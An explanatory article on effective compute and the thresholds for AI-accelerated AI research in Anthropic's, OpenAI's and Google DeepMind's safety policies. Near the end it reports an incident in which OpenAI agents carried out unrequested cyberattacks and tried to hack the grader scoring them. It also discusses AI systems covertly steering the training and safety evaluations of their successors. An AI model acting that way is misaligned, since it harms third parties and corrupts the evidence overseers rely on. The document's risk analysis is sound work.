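# Dramatic acceleration of effective AI scaling as a risk threshold: definition, measurement and evidence

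## What effective compute is and how its growth is counted

Effective compute measures how much an AI training run achieves, expressed as an amount of computing. It combines the amount of arithmetic done during training with how much the training methods get out of each operation, so researchers can put gains from bigger computers and from better ideas on one scale. Since October 2024, Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, has treated a sharp acceleration in the growth of effective compute as a sign of catastrophic risk. OpenAI and Google DeepMind have comparable provisions in their safety policies.

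### Training and the scaling law

A language model is a very large set of numbers, its parameters, which training adjusts step by step until the model predicts text well. Each adjustment requires arithmetic, and the total number of arithmetic operations in a training run is its training compute, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP). According to *GATE* (2025), an economic model of AI from the research group Epoch AI, one Nvidia H100 chip performs about 10^15 operations a second, or 3 × 10^22 a year. A run of 10^25 FLOP would take a single chip more than three hundred years, so developers use thousands at once.

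Training has two broad stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next piece of text across an enormous corpus. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), regards pretraining as the source of the intelligence that most other techniques only harness. Post-training is everything developers do to the model afterwards. They fine-tune it on chosen examples, connect it to tools and, above all, use reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and training strengthens the behaviour that earned a reward. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) describes reinforcement learning as the stage that teaches models to solve science problems, write code and behave as assistants.

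The standard measure of pretraining is the loss, the model's average error in predicting text that developers kept out of the training data. The model assigns a probability to each word or word fragment that actually comes next, and the loss is the average negative logarithm of those probabilities. The exponential of the loss is called perplexity. A perplexity of 10 means that the model's predictions are, on average, as uncertain as a choice among ten equally likely continuations.

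Loss falls with training compute in a regular way, which researchers call a scaling law:

L = L∞ + aC^(−α)

Here L is the loss and C is the training compute. L∞ is the floor, the error that would remain with unlimited compute because text is partly unpredictable. The constant a sets the size of the reducible part above that floor, and the exponent α, a small positive number, sets how quickly that part shrinks as compute grows. If α is 0.05, each tenfold increase in compute cuts what remains of the reducible part by about 11 per cent. Because multiplying compute by a given factor always cuts the reducible part by the same proportion, people in the field almost always think about compute in factors rather than differences.

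The formula is a simplification. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) starts from a version with two reducible terms, one that shrinks as the number of parameters N grows and one that shrinks as the amount of training text D grows. Training compute C is roughly 6ND, so if a developer splits each compute budget optimally between N and D, the two terms combine into a single power of C.

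### Counting better methods as extra compute

The constants in a scaling law are specific to one way of training, so a better architecture, a better training procedure or cleaner data gives a different curve. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* describes this as a leftward shift of the curve on a graph of capability against training compute, because the new method reaches each level of capability with less compute. The size of that shift is the gain in algorithmic efficiency. The change can also be measured as an upward shift, meaning more capability for the same compute, and *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) contains estimates of both kinds.

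Effective compute is the physical training compute times that gain:

effective compute = efficiency multiplier × training compute

The multiplier is 1 for a baseline method and rises as methods improve. *GATE* expresses it as the number of "effective FLOPs" that one raw FLOP is worth. Suppose a baseline model used 10^25 FLOP, and a newer model uses 3 × 10^25 FLOP with methods that are three times as efficient. The newer model's effective compute is 9 × 10^25 FLOP, so it should perform as well as a model built with the old methods and nine times the baseline's operations.

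Hernandez and Brown (2020), in *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, gave an early version of this idea. They imagined scaling up the models of 2012 with more compute, parameters and data, and some tuning "but nothing more clever than that", until they matched the models of 2018. They had first thought of asking what an elite team of 2012 could have done with a huge computer, but gave that up because nobody could observe the answer.

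Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), the company's public commitment on catastrophic risk, defines effective compute similarly. Effective compute grows by a factor of K when a pretrained model's performance on relevant tasks improves as much as it would if the baseline model's training compute were scaled up by K. In the example above, K is 9. Anthropic planned to track the measure during pretraining on a weighted mix of datasets in areas such as coding and science. It also called the method an open research question and said it might replace the metric.

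Post-training fits this definition badly, as Anthropic's testing rule shows. A model was due for a comprehensive assessment if it had at least four times the effective compute of the last model given one, or if six months' worth of fine-tuning and similar improvements had accumulated. The second condition was measured in time because Anthropic had no metric for what those improvements were worth. Researchers measure the effect of a single technique by its compute-equivalent gain, the factor by which training compute would have had to increase to give the same improvement. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) defines this gain formally: if the old method uses compute C, the new one matches it with C/f(C), where f is the gain. The gain depends on C because some techniques help large runs much more than small ones.

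Some improvements are hard to fit into this count. A model can perform better when it uses more compute to answer. In *GATE*, ten to a hundred times more compute at that stage can substitute for about ten times more training compute, up to a limit. Distillation, in which a small model learns from the outputs of a larger "teacher" model, is harder to count. Epoch AI cites DistilBERT, a small language model that kept 97 per cent of its teacher's capabilities for 3 per cent of the compute. This looks like a thirtyfold gain in efficiency only because the count omits the compute that went into the teacher. Distillation also does not by itself let a developer surpass the best existing model with the same budget.

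### Inferring the multiplier

Developers can count the operations used in training, but they have to infer the efficiency multiplier by comparing performance. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, guesses how AI companies do this and illustrates it with invented numbers. A company trains its best model of 2025 with 10^25 FLOP and its best model of 2026 with 3 × 10^25. It measures the 2026 model's performance and uses the 2025 scaling curve to estimate how much compute the old methods would have needed to match it. If the estimate is 10^26 FLOP, dividing by the 3 × 10^25 used in 2026 gives an efficiency gain of about 3. The company therefore estimates the total growth in effective compute first, here a factor of ten, and then divides out the growth in physical compute to get the multiplier.

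Solving the scaling law for C shows how delicate this is. The compute that the baseline method would need to reach a loss L is

C = (a / (L − L∞))^(1/α)

When α is 0.05, the exponent 1/α is 20, so a 1 per cent error in the reducible loss causes an error of about 20 per cent in effective compute. The floor L∞ is also estimated, often poorly. Ho and colleagues could not estimate it reliably from their data and left it out of most of their models, though this hardly changed their estimates of the pace of progress.

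The comparison is more reliable at a level of performance that old methods reached. Hernandez and Brown took AlexNet, a 2012 image-recognition network, and measured how much compute later networks needed to equal its accuracy. By 2019 the best needed 44 times less. Even this result depends on small choices. AlexNet was within a third of a percentage point of its final accuracy after 62 of its 90 passes through the training data, and if its makers had stopped there, the gain would have been 30-fold. The gain also depends on the task. In machine translation, Hernandez and Brown found a 61-fold gain in three years.

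Even that kind of check is missing at the frontier, because it would mean spending a record sum on obsolete methods. Ho and colleagues extrapolated their trend to a 22,000-fold efficiency gain between 2014 and 2023, but cautioned that they did not directly observe a gain of even 10,000-fold anywhere in their data. Any figure for the rate of effective scaling therefore depends on assumptions about a training run that nobody carried out. Past models, controlled experiments, loss curves and internal laboratory records each test different assumptions, and none is enough to establish the figure on its own.

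### Yearly factors and what "twice as fast" means

The rate of effective scaling is the factor by which the effective compute of the most capable model grows in a year. Its components, such as growth in training compute and in algorithmic efficiency, multiply because a better method applies to every operation, including the added ones. Hernandez and Brown estimated that the compute in the largest training runs grew 300,000-fold between 2012 and 2018 while algorithmic efficiency rose 25-fold, and multiplied the two to get a 7.5-million-fold increase in effective compute. Growth also multiplies across years, so tenfold a year gives a hundredfold in two years and a thousandfold in three.

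Logarithms turn these products into sums. If physical compute grows fourfold in a year and efficiency 2.8-fold, effective compute grows about elevenfold, and the logarithm of its growth is the sum of the logarithms of 4 and 2.8. Many estimates are given as doubling times instead. *Algorithmic progress in computer vision* (2022) states that if the compute needed for a fixed performance halves every year, effective compute doubles every year, even with no new chips. The reciprocals of doubling times can be added, so if physical compute doubles every six months and efficiency every eight, effective compute doubles about every three and a half months.

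Growth in effective compute can be meaningfully divided between its sources only on a logarithmic scale, because the sources multiply. Ho and colleagues combined a 22,000-fold efficiency gain with a roughly million-fold growth in physical compute, for a total of about 22 billion-fold. The efficiency gain accounts for around two-fifths of that total in logarithms, though it looks negligible beside the million when the plain numbers are compared.

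Doubling the speed of progress fits two years of growth into one, so it squares the yearly growth factor rather than doubling it. For example, the time horizon, a well-known measure of AI ability, is the length of task, in human working time, that a model can complete. *METR time horizons now 10x year* reports that the evaluation group METR first found it doubling every seven months, or growing about 3.3-fold a year. For newer models, the doubling time halved to about three and a half months, which raised the yearly factor to roughly 10, about the square of 3.3.

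| Yearly factor | Doubling time | Yearly factor at twice the speed |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 7.6 months | 9 |
| 10 | 3.6 months | 100 |
| 35 | 2.3 months | 1,225 |

The last row matters for policy because Anthropic put the normal pace at roughly 35-fold a year and so arrived at a threshold of about 1,000-fold. Doubling the annual growth factor from 35 to 70 would be an acceleration of only 20 per cent. Because the threshold comes from squaring the normal pace, overestimating that pace by a factor of two makes the threshold four times too high.

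### Level, rate and acceleration

Arguments about AI progress often confuse the level of capability, the rate of improvement, and acceleration, which is an increase in that rate. Epoch AI's Capabilities Index is a single score fitted to results on many benchmarks. OpenAI's o1, released in December 2024, reached a level of about 143 on this index. Epoch AI found that the top score had risen at a rate of 14 points a year since September 2024, when the first reasoning models (models that work through a problem at length before they answer) appeared. The rate for models without such reasoning was 6 points a year. The change from 6 to 14 points a year is an acceleration, with a ratio of about 2.3 between the two rates.

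A high level of effective compute doesn't show that it is growing quickly, and quick growth doesn't show acceleration, which means that the growth rate itself is rising. If effective compute grew tenfold every year for a decade, its logarithm would rise in a straight line and there would be no acceleration, even if each year's models astonished people who remembered the previous year's.

The amount of acceleration found also depends on the measure. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, fitted two straight lines to the losses OpenAI had published for its own models. Loss fell by 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, about seven times faster. This factor of seven is not comparable with the 2.3 figure, which is based on index points rather than loss. On a fixed scaling curve, loss falls by less each year even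 when effective compute grows at a steady rate.

Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* that no measure of AI capability has equal units, in the way that a degree Celsius is always the same amount of "hotter". Lewis holds that one needs such units to say that progress is exponential or that one model was a big leap. Effective compute partly answers this objection, because a factor of ten always means ten times the baseline's operations. However, its definition does not guarantee that a factor of ten brings the same increase in what a model can do at every point on the curve.

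A capability threshold is a level of AI capability, fixed in advance, at which a developer's existing safeguards would no longer be enough and it must strengthen them. One of Anthropic's thresholds is the ability to significantly help people with basic technical training make and use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and evaluators can test a single model for that. The threshold for effective scaling is the ability to cause a dramatic acceleration, which Anthropic specified in 2025 as two years of average progress within one year. This is also a capability of a model, but it shows up as a change in the pace of the whole field, which a single test of one model cannot show.

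## How the threshold has been written and rewritten

### One threshold, then two

The first version of Anthropic's policy, from September 2023, had no threshold for the automation of AI research. Its autonomy threshold covered models that could replicate themselves and adapt without human help. In version 2.0, which took effect on October 15, 2024, Anthropic downgraded the autonomy threshold to a checkpoint and added a threshold for systems that can significantly advance AI development. According to the changelog in *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), Anthropic added the new threshold because such systems could bring advances too rapid and unpredictable for the company to evaluate in time, and because they might be an early sign that AI could automate research in other fields.

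The 2024 threshold covered two different abilities, doing a junior researcher's job and speeding up the whole field. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.1* (March 2025) separated them. A model reached AI R&D-4 if it could do the whole job of an entry-level researcher who works remotely for Anthropic. It reached AI R&D-5 if it could cause "dramatic acceleration in the rate of effective scaling", which called for stronger protection against theft of the model. The split made sense because an AI system that does a junior researcher's job may save salaries but barely change the pace of progress, if a shortage of junior labour was not what held the field back.

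Under Anthropic's definition, a model would reach AI R&D-5 if the company observed or projected that the effective compute of the world's most capable model, whoever built it, grew as much in one year as in two average years between early 2018 and early 2024. Anthropic did not require this measurement for every new model. It set an earlier checkpoint, the ability to do on its own a wide range of software engineering tasks that take a human expert two to eight hours, and treated any model below the checkpoint as below both thresholds.

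These policies also used effective compute to decide when to retest a model, which was required after a fourfold increase or six months of post-training improvements. Until October 2024 the interval was three months, and Anthropic found that this shorter interval pushed teams to run evaluations when they should have been improving them. The company also dropped a requirement that tests leave a sixfold scaling margin below a threshold, because it could not predict such margins with confidence. In its log of policy changes, Anthropic (2026) acknowledges that it had not explicitly designed its tests in one domain to establish that margin.

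At the growth rates Anthropic assumed, compute and algorithms together raised effective compute about twelvefold a year, so a fourfold increase took just under seven months, roughly matching the six-month limit for post-training. If progress had doubled in speed, the fourfold trigger would have been reached in less than three and a half months, but the post-training limit would have stayed at six. The rule would therefore have missed an acceleration that came only from post-training. The 2026 versions have no such rule, and Anthropic instead publishes a report on its models' risks every three to six months.

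### The 1,000-fold trigger taken apart

Anthropic estimated that the average pace of effective scaling from 2018 to 2024 was about 35-fold a year. It multiplied three estimates of annual growth: 4.2-fold from the compute used to train frontier models, 2.8-fold from better algorithms, and 3-fold from post-training. The compute and algorithm figures come from studies by Epoch AI. Anthropic calls the post-training figure an "informal estimate".

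4.2 × 2.8 × 3 ≈ 35

35² = 1,225, which Anthropic rounds to about 1,000

The rounding matters little, since a thousandfold increase is 1.94 years of growth at the old pace instead of two. The informal estimate of post-training gains matters much more. If those gains were 2-fold a year, the baseline falls to about 24-fold and the trigger to about 550-fold. If they were 5-fold, the trigger rises to about 3,500-fold. Anthropic had no better figure to use because it lacked a metric for post-training improvements. Its formal definition of effective compute also covered only pretrained models, so strictly speaking it excluded post-training, one of the three factors in the baseline.

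Chips, power and money limit the growth of compute, and AI systems that do research cannot do much about those limits within a year. It is therefore worth working out how fast training methods would have to improve if compute kept growing at its usual 4.2-fold. At the baseline, algorithms and post-training together contribute 2.8 × 3 = 8.4-fold a year. To bring the total to 1,225-fold, they would have to contribute

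1,225 / 4.2 ≈ 290-fold

On a logarithmic scale, the ratio of this speed to the normal one is log 290 / log 8.4, or about 2.7. Methods would have to make two years and eight months of ordinary progress in twelve months. The general rule is

required speed-up of methods = 2 + (log of yearly compute growth / log of yearly growth from methods)

The 2 reflects the need for methods to make two years of their own progress in one. The fraction reflects the need for them to also make up for the extra year of progress that compute does not provide. The more a field has relied on bigger computers, the harder it is for better methods alone to double its speed. It is harder still if AI speeds up only the algorithms and post-training keeps contributing its usual 3-fold. Algorithms would then have to improve about 97-fold a year instead of 2.8-fold, nearly four and a half times their normal speed.

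The 2025 definition also had a gap in that its numerical criterion didn't mention causes, even though the threshold's name refers to a model's ability to *cause* acceleration. If methods had improved at their ordinary pace and a company had raised the compute of the largest training run about 146-fold in a year, effective compute would have grown 1,225-fold without any help from AI. No company was likely to find the money for that. But a smaller surge in spending, combined with a modest speed-up from AI, could also have met the criterion, and the definition offered no way to distinguish that mixture from research that AI had really automated.

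### The rewrites of February and April 2026

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0*, a complete rewrite that took effect on February 24, 2026, dropped the 1,000-fold figure. The threshold now applied to AI systems that could fully automate, or dramatically accelerate, the work of large, top-tier research teams in any field where fast progress could threaten international security or upset the balance of power. Anthropic named energy, robotics, weapons development and AI itself. It limited its evaluations to AI research for the time being, because that field probably suits current systems best and is easier to assess. Under its "working operationalization", a model would cross the threshold once Anthropic determined that it could compress two years of 2018–2024 AI progress into one year.

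The new wording kept the historical period and the factor of two but no longer specified a unit, so "AI progress" could mean effective compute, benchmark scores or the output of researchers. The threshold also now concerned what one model could bring about, rather than the growth of the world's best model.

The same rewrite removed AI R&D-4, the entry-level threshold. Two weeks earlier, Anthropic had determined that its model Claude Opus 4.6 did not cross it, while admitting that ruling this out was becoming harder and took more subjective judgment than the company liked. The rewrite gave a separate entry to sabotage by AI systems working inside the company, the danger Anthropic had associated with AI R&D-4. The threshold for automated research also became less binding. In 2025 it had committed Anthropic to specific safeguards, but from February 2026 it was tied to recommendations for the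 whole industry, which Anthropic said it could not commit to following alone.

Readers soon pointed out that the February wording could mean either that AI doubles the rate at which AI capabilities improve or that it doubles researchers' productivity. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.1* (2026), effective April 2, specifies the first meaning, the rate at which "aggregate capabilities" improve, and gives an example. If compute normally grows 3-fold in a year and algorithmic efficiency also improves 3-fold, effective compute grows 9-fold, and doubling the rate of progress would mean roughly 81-fold growth in a year.

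If compute keeps growing 3-fold, the remaining 27-fold growth has to come from algorithms. Since 27 is 3 × 3 × 3, algorithmic progress has to triple in speed. That is more than the 2.7 times implied by the 2025 figures, because compute makes up a larger share of the baseline in this example.

Suppose, in the same example, that AI doubles researchers' productivity and this doubles the speed of algorithmic progress, which Anthropic warns it need not do. Algorithms then contribute a 9-fold gain and compute a 3-fold gain, for a total of 27-fold, which is only one and a half times the normal pace. A company could therefore meet the threshold on the productivity reading and still be well short of it on the reading Anthropic intended.

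The 9-fold figure is only an illustration. If it were a new estimate of the baseline, the trigger would have dropped from about 1,000-fold to 81-fold.

Version 3.1 also made an arguably more important edit, to the baseline. Anthropic had previously compared progress with the 2018 to 2024 average, but now compared it with the rate it would expect "in the absence of significant AI contributions to AI R&D". Nobody can observe how fast AI would be improving today without help from AI systems, whereas the historical average, though hard to measure, was a fact about the past. Anthropic described the edits as minor on its updates page, but in the policy's changelog it acknowledged "some substantive changes" meant to bring the threshold closer to what it had intended.

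### The test in force since July 2026

Two more revisions in the spring dealt with other matters. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) then changed the threshold again on July 8. Anthropic (2026) still listed this version as the latest on December 2.

Models can now meet Anthropic's threshold by substitution. The company must determine that they would be able to replace all its research scientists and research engineers at competitive cost, which it defines as within a factor of five. It does not have to actually replace anyone. The cost limit excludes cases where AI can do all the work, but only at a price no company would pay. This is a far higher bar than AI R&D-4, which concerned one entry-level employee, because the whole staff includes the people who decide which experiments are worth running.

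The alternative is dramatic acceleration, which has two conditions. First, Anthropic must "observe or expect" double the rate of progress in aggregate capabilities, so it can cross the threshold based on a forecast. Second, it must be plausible that the doubling is substantially due to the automation of research or engineering, and not to more staff, more compute or a general rise in productivity. The automation must also make even greater acceleration "seem likely" if the trend continues. In April, the wording was that greater acceleration "could" follow.

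The threshold requires only a plausible case that automation is a main cause of the doubling, but it requires further acceleration to be likely. The weaker standard for cause is sensible for an early warning, since proof would take time that a company in the middle of such an acceleration might not have. However, it leaves room for dispute, because almost any acceleration in a laboratory where AI writes much of the code is *plausibly* due to AI.

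The main change in July was to the baseline for "double". Anthropic now requires progress to be twice as fast as both the rate it would expect without significant AI contributions and the fastest extended rate it has observed without them.

The no-AI baseline matters when spending surges. Suppose effective compute has historically grown 35-fold a year, and a company buys so many chips that it would reach 200-fold without any help from AI. Growth of 1,225-fold would be double the historical rate but only about a third faster than the company would have managed anyway. Doubling the no-AI rate would require 40,000-fold growth.

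The historical baseline matters in the opposite situation, where the other sources of progress are slowing. Suppose that chips become scarce and hiring slows, so that effective compute would grow only 6-fold a year without AI, and that help from AI brings the total back up to 35-fold. Since 35 is roughly 6 squared, the field is moving about twice as fast as it would without AI, but no faster than in previous years. There was a good case that this crossed the threshold under the April wording, but it falls far short under the July wording.

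Anthropic explains the change in its changelog. If the overall rate is constant or falling, there could be a strong argument that the trend will continue, with the slowdown elsewhere still offsetting the speed-up from AI. The company wants the threshold to capture "the onset of dramatic recursive self-improvement", the point at which AI's improvements to AI begin to speed up further improvements, and a constant or falling rate is poor evidence of that. It adds that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize".

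The argument is reasonable, but it depends on the slowdown continuing. Growth in chips and staff can only fall to zero, and if AI's contribution is still rising when that happens, the total starts to climb. By then, AI already accounts for most of it. A company that waits for the total to double will see this later than one that tracks AI's contribution directly. Anthropic seems to have accepted the delay in exchange for fewer false alarms, though it says that adding earlier or more easily measured thresholds with less demanding safeguards may be sensible.

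A footnote to the historical baseline defines "extended" progress as progress over at least three model generations. Without this rule, one exceptional model could set the record. Suppose three successive models, released four months apart, gain 3, 9 and 3 points on some capability index. The best single step equals 27 points a year, but the average over all three is 15. The threshold is twice the baseline, so Anthropic would look for 30 points a year under the rule, rather than 54. The footnote therefore makes the threshold easier to reach and less sensitive to luck. It applies only to the baseline. For the faster rate, Anthropic requires only two years' worth of baseline progress in one year, and it can count progress it *expects*, so it need not wait for the year to pass.

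To set the historical baseline, someone has to decide when AI's contributions became significant. Growth in Epoch AI's Capabilities Index rose from 6 to 14 points a year with the arrival of reasoning models, and the same data can give two different triggers. If people did most of the work behind the faster trend, it belongs in the baseline and the trigger is 28 points a year. If AI already contributed significantly, the baseline is 6 points and the trigger is 12. The index has already passed 12, but the no-AI baseline and the condition about cause would still have to be satisfied.

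The policy also does not tie "aggregate capabilities" to any particular measure. A footnote keeps the worked example of 9-fold and 81-fold growth, which still uses effective compute to illustrate what doubling means, but Anthropic may judge this by benchmark scores or anything else it finds convincing. The 2025 trigger was a specific number, but it was based on a guess and did not depend on what caused the acceleration. The current wording describes the danger much better but is much harder for outsiders to check.

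### OpenAI's and Google DeepMind's thresholds

The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework sets two thresholds for AI self-improvement. A model reaches the lower one, High, if its effect is like giving every OpenAI researcher a very capable mid-career research engineer as an assistant, compared with how those researchers worked in 2024. It reaches Critical if it can improve itself recursively, with AI research fully automated. Either of two indicators is enough for Critical. The leading indicator is an AI agent that outperforms human research scientists. The lagging indicator is an improvement the size of a model generation, such as the step from OpenAI's o1 to o3, in a fifth of the time that equivalent progress took in 2024, sustained for several months. OpenAI gives four weeks as an example, which implies about twenty weeks at the 2024 pace.

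A fivefold speed-up is more extreme than it sounds next to Anthropic's twofold one, because it raises the yearly growth factor to the fifth power. Over a full year, the 9-fold baseline in Anthropic's example would become about 59,000-fold, and the 35-fold baseline of 2025 would become more than 50 million-fold. On the 2025 figures, if compute grew no faster than usual, methods would have to improve almost eight times as fast as normal. However, "a generation" is a looser unit than effective compute, because companies decide for themselves what to call a new generation. A company that released smaller updates more often could seem to speed up without making any more progress.

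The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework has two levels for machine learning research. A model reaches the acceleration level if its use in AI development has made AI progress substantially faster than the historical rate. It reaches the automation level if it can fully automate the work of any team at Google that focuses on improving AI, at roughly comparable total cost.

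| Threshold | What it tests | Speed required | Point of comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, substitution | Capability | None | Its entire research staff, within a factor of 5 in cost |
| Anthropic, acceleration | Observed or expected rate, and its cause | 2 times | The rate without AI and the fastest past rate |
| OpenAI, High | Help given to researchers | None | OpenAI's researchers in 2024 |
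| OpenAI, Critical, leading indicator | Capability | None | Human research scientists |
| OpenAI, Critical, lagging indicator | Observed rate | 5 times, for several months | Progress in 2024 |
| Google DeepMind, acceleration | Observed rate, and its cause | "Substantial", with no figure | Historical rates |
| Google DeepMind, automation | Capability | None | Any AI research team at Google, at similar cost |

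OpenAI's High threshold should be met first. It requires only a very good assistant, and people with very good assistants may still spend much of their time waiting for experiments to finish. Google DeepMind's acceleration level could be met next, at well under a doubling, depending on how the company interprets "substantially", but only after the acceleration has happened. Anthropic's acceleration test sets a stricter number but may still be met earlier, because a forecast is enough. OpenAI's lagging indicator would almost certainly be the last of the speed tests to be met.

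It is harder to say whether full substitution would come before or after the pace doubles. If automation proceeds task by task, the pace could double while people still do the tasks that are hardest for AI. If a shortage of computing power for experiments limits research, AI could replace the whole staff without doubling the pace.

METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on November 5, 2026, found it plausible that the models of mid-July had crossed the threshold. On November 9, in the documentation for its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, Anthropic wrote that it did not consider that model to have met the threshold, though it called the assessment uncertain. Zinner's *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (2026) reports that the next day, in an amendment to its prospectus, the company stated that it had met the threshold,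 based on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models. Zinner points out that Anthropic's two statements can both be true, because the first is about a single model and the second is about where the company expects its research to go.

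## Why fast progress is treated as a danger in itself

Harm comes from weapons, cyberattacks or AI systems that people no longer control, not from the speed of progress itself. Anthropic has separate thresholds for chemical and biological weapons and for sabotage by AI. The five arguments for adding a threshold on speed rest on different premises, and some are much stronger than others.

### Safeguards that arrive late

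It takes months to test a model and build protections against its misuse, and often years to pass a law. If capabilities grow faster but this work does not speed up, people will still be dealing with one generation of models when the next arrives. *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026) reports on a workshop held in July 2025 by the Center for Security and Emerging Technology at Georgetown University. It identifies the loss of time to react and the loss of human oversight as the two main ways in which automated AI research could make AI more dangerous to society.

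Anthropic ran into this problem before any declared acceleration. It supported an extensive laboratory trial to find out whether its models help people do dangerous biology. The results were ambiguous, partly because such studies take so long that more powerful models are available by the time they finish.

Suppose a safety review takes six months. If effective compute grows 9-fold a year, the baseline Anthropic uses as an illustration, it grows threefold during the review (the square root of 9). At double that pace, or 81-fold a year, it grows ninefold, so by the end of the review the best model is a year of progress at the baseline rate ahead of the one the reviewers studied. To keep the gap at threefold, they would have to finish in three months.

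A pace that doubles and then holds steady is the milder possibility, because Anthropic's threshold also requires that further acceleration seem likely. If the pace rises smoothly from two to four times normal during the review, AI makes almost a year and a half's worth of normal progress in that time.

| Pace during a six-month review | Years of ordinary progress | Growth on a 9-fold baseline | Growth on a 35-fold baseline |
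|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 0.5 | 3-fold | 6-fold |
| Twice normal | 1 | 9-fold | 35-fold |
| Rising from 2 to 4 times normal | 1.4 | 24-fold | 170-fold |

Anthropic's risk reports, which come out every three to six months, have the same weakness. Each covers the company's models as of a date up to 30 days before publication, so just before a new report comes out, the last one can be seven months out of date. At the doubled pace, that is equivalent to fourteen months of ordinary progress. Anthropic partly corrects for this with a rule triggered by risk, not by date. If it determines that a model in internal use could pose significantly greater risks of sabotage or automated research than any it has analysed publicly, it must publish an analysis within 30 days. This rule works better under acceleration, as long as staff promptly recognise that a model is more dangerous.

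### Dangers that arrive together

Another reason Anthropic gives for watching AI research in particular is that faster AI progress could make every other threat in its policy develop very quickly, so that the dangers come sooner and closer together.

When dangerous capabilities arrive closer together, even a modest speed-up can leave a safeguards team that had been keeping up permanently behind. If a new capability appears every twelve months and the team needs nine months to prepare for each, it always has three months to spare. If the pace doubles, a new capability appears every six months, and a team that was ready for one is three months late for the next, six months late for the one after that, and further behind each time.

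This simple version assumes that the team handles one danger at a time and works no faster than before. More staff could solve the problem if the company hired them early enough.

### Leads that become decisive

If two companies use the same methods but one is six months ahead, the leader has three times the follower's effective compute at the baseline growth rate of 9-fold a year. If the whole field doubles its pace, a six-month lead becomes a ninefold advantage. If only the leader doubles its pace, because its own AI systems do its research, it grows 81-fold in a year while the follower grows 9-fold. The threefold gap then becomes 27-fold, and the follower would need a year and a half at its existing pace to cover it.

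Such a gap would be decisive only if it translated into economic or military power and the leader used that power before others copied its methods or responded. Toner and colleagues argue, more cautiously, that faster research may widen the gap between the systems inside AI companies and the ones the public can use. That would give the companies more power over everyone else and leave outsiders less able to manage the risks. Enormous acceleration could happen in secret, with few visible effects until the resulting systems start operating in the outside world.

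The quickest way to catch up with the leader in AI is to steal its model's weights, the numbers that training produces, which can be copied like any other data. A state that stole the weights of a model able to do AI research, and had enough chips to run it, would gain much of the leader's advantage at once and could use the model to extend that advantage. This is why Anthropic attached strong security requirements to a threshold that is nominally about speed.

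Faster progress would also leave a leading company that wanted to use its lead for safety work with less time to do so. A threefold advantage in effective compute lasts six months at the normal pace but only three at the doubled pace.

### AI systems that shape their successors

Anthropic warns that AI systems that do much of a company's research could manipulate how the company trains and deploys their successors, and also the evidence people use to judge whether those successors are safe. For this to happen, a system must have goals its developers did not intend and be able to act on them without being noticed, and people must not be checking closely enough. Checks could weaken as automation increases because, according to Toner and colleagues, research would probably produce less that people can read, and competition would leave them less time to read it.

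There is some evidence that AI agents will interfere with assessments of their own work. *We Must Pace the Frontier*, by Anthropic's chief executive (Amodei, 2026), describes an incident named after Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. A swarm of OpenAI's agents carried out unrequested cyberattacks unrelated to their task, and also tried to hack the "grader" that evaluated their performance. Nobody was hurt and the economic damage was minimal. Tampering with a grader is much less serious than secretly steering the training of a later model, but it does show agents targeting the evidence about themselves.

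Speed is secondary in this argument, because AI systems that replaced a company's researchers without speeding up research would have the same opportunities. Anthropic's substitution test would also cover those systems.

### A preview of other fields

Anthropic treats the ability to do AI research as an early warning for other fields, such as weapons development, because it assumes that a system with this ability could soon do other research too.

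The workshop participants were split on this. Toner and colleagues trace the disagreement to sample efficiency, meaning how little data an AI system needs to learn a new task, and to how far a field depends on serial experimentation, where each trial has to finish before anyone can design the next. AI research suits AI systems well because the experiments run on computers and the results are often easy to score. But somebody has to physically build and test a new material or weapon, and simulation may not be a good enough replacement. This is the weakest of the five arguments as a forecast, because crossing the threshold in AI research would give little idea of how long other fields would take to follow.

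### Is a separate category needed?

If harm comes from what models can do, capability thresholds should be enough. A developer could test whether its models can help with weapons, hack or commit sabotage, and ignore how quickly they reached each level.

In practice, such levels are hard to recognise when they arrive. Anthropic's models came to pass most of the quick biology tests, so the company could no longer argue that the risk was low, but those tests were not enough to show that it was high either. In a slow field there is time to settle the question before the next model appears. Safeguards also take time to build, so a developer has to start before a model reaches the level:

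margin needed = (yearly growth factor)^(years needed to prepare)

With baseline growth of 35-fold a year, six months of preparation requires a buffer of about sixfold, the same size as the one in Anthropic's first policy. If the pace doubles, a sixfold buffer lasts only three months, and six months of preparation requires a 35-fold buffer.

The case for treating fast progress as a separate category of danger rests mainly on timing and on leads. Widening the margins as the pace rises would require predicting how far a model is from a dangerous level, and Anthropic dropped its buffer because it could not do this. A threshold on speed is a cruder warning that the existing margins no longer give enough time. Level thresholds also miss the danger of a decisive lead, which depends on the distance between competitors. Sabotage adds little to the case, since a level threshold covers it and Anthropic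 already has one.

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor object on different grounds. They argue in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that a technology changes the world only as fast as people and organisations adopt it. Factories took decades to get the full benefit of electricity, because owners had to redesign the buildings and the work. If AI is similar, laboratory research could double in speed while hospitals and ministries barely changed. Toner and colleagues also consider such a lag possible, if AI systems need a lot of new data or slow trial and error to work outside AI research. They think the lag could give governments time to act.

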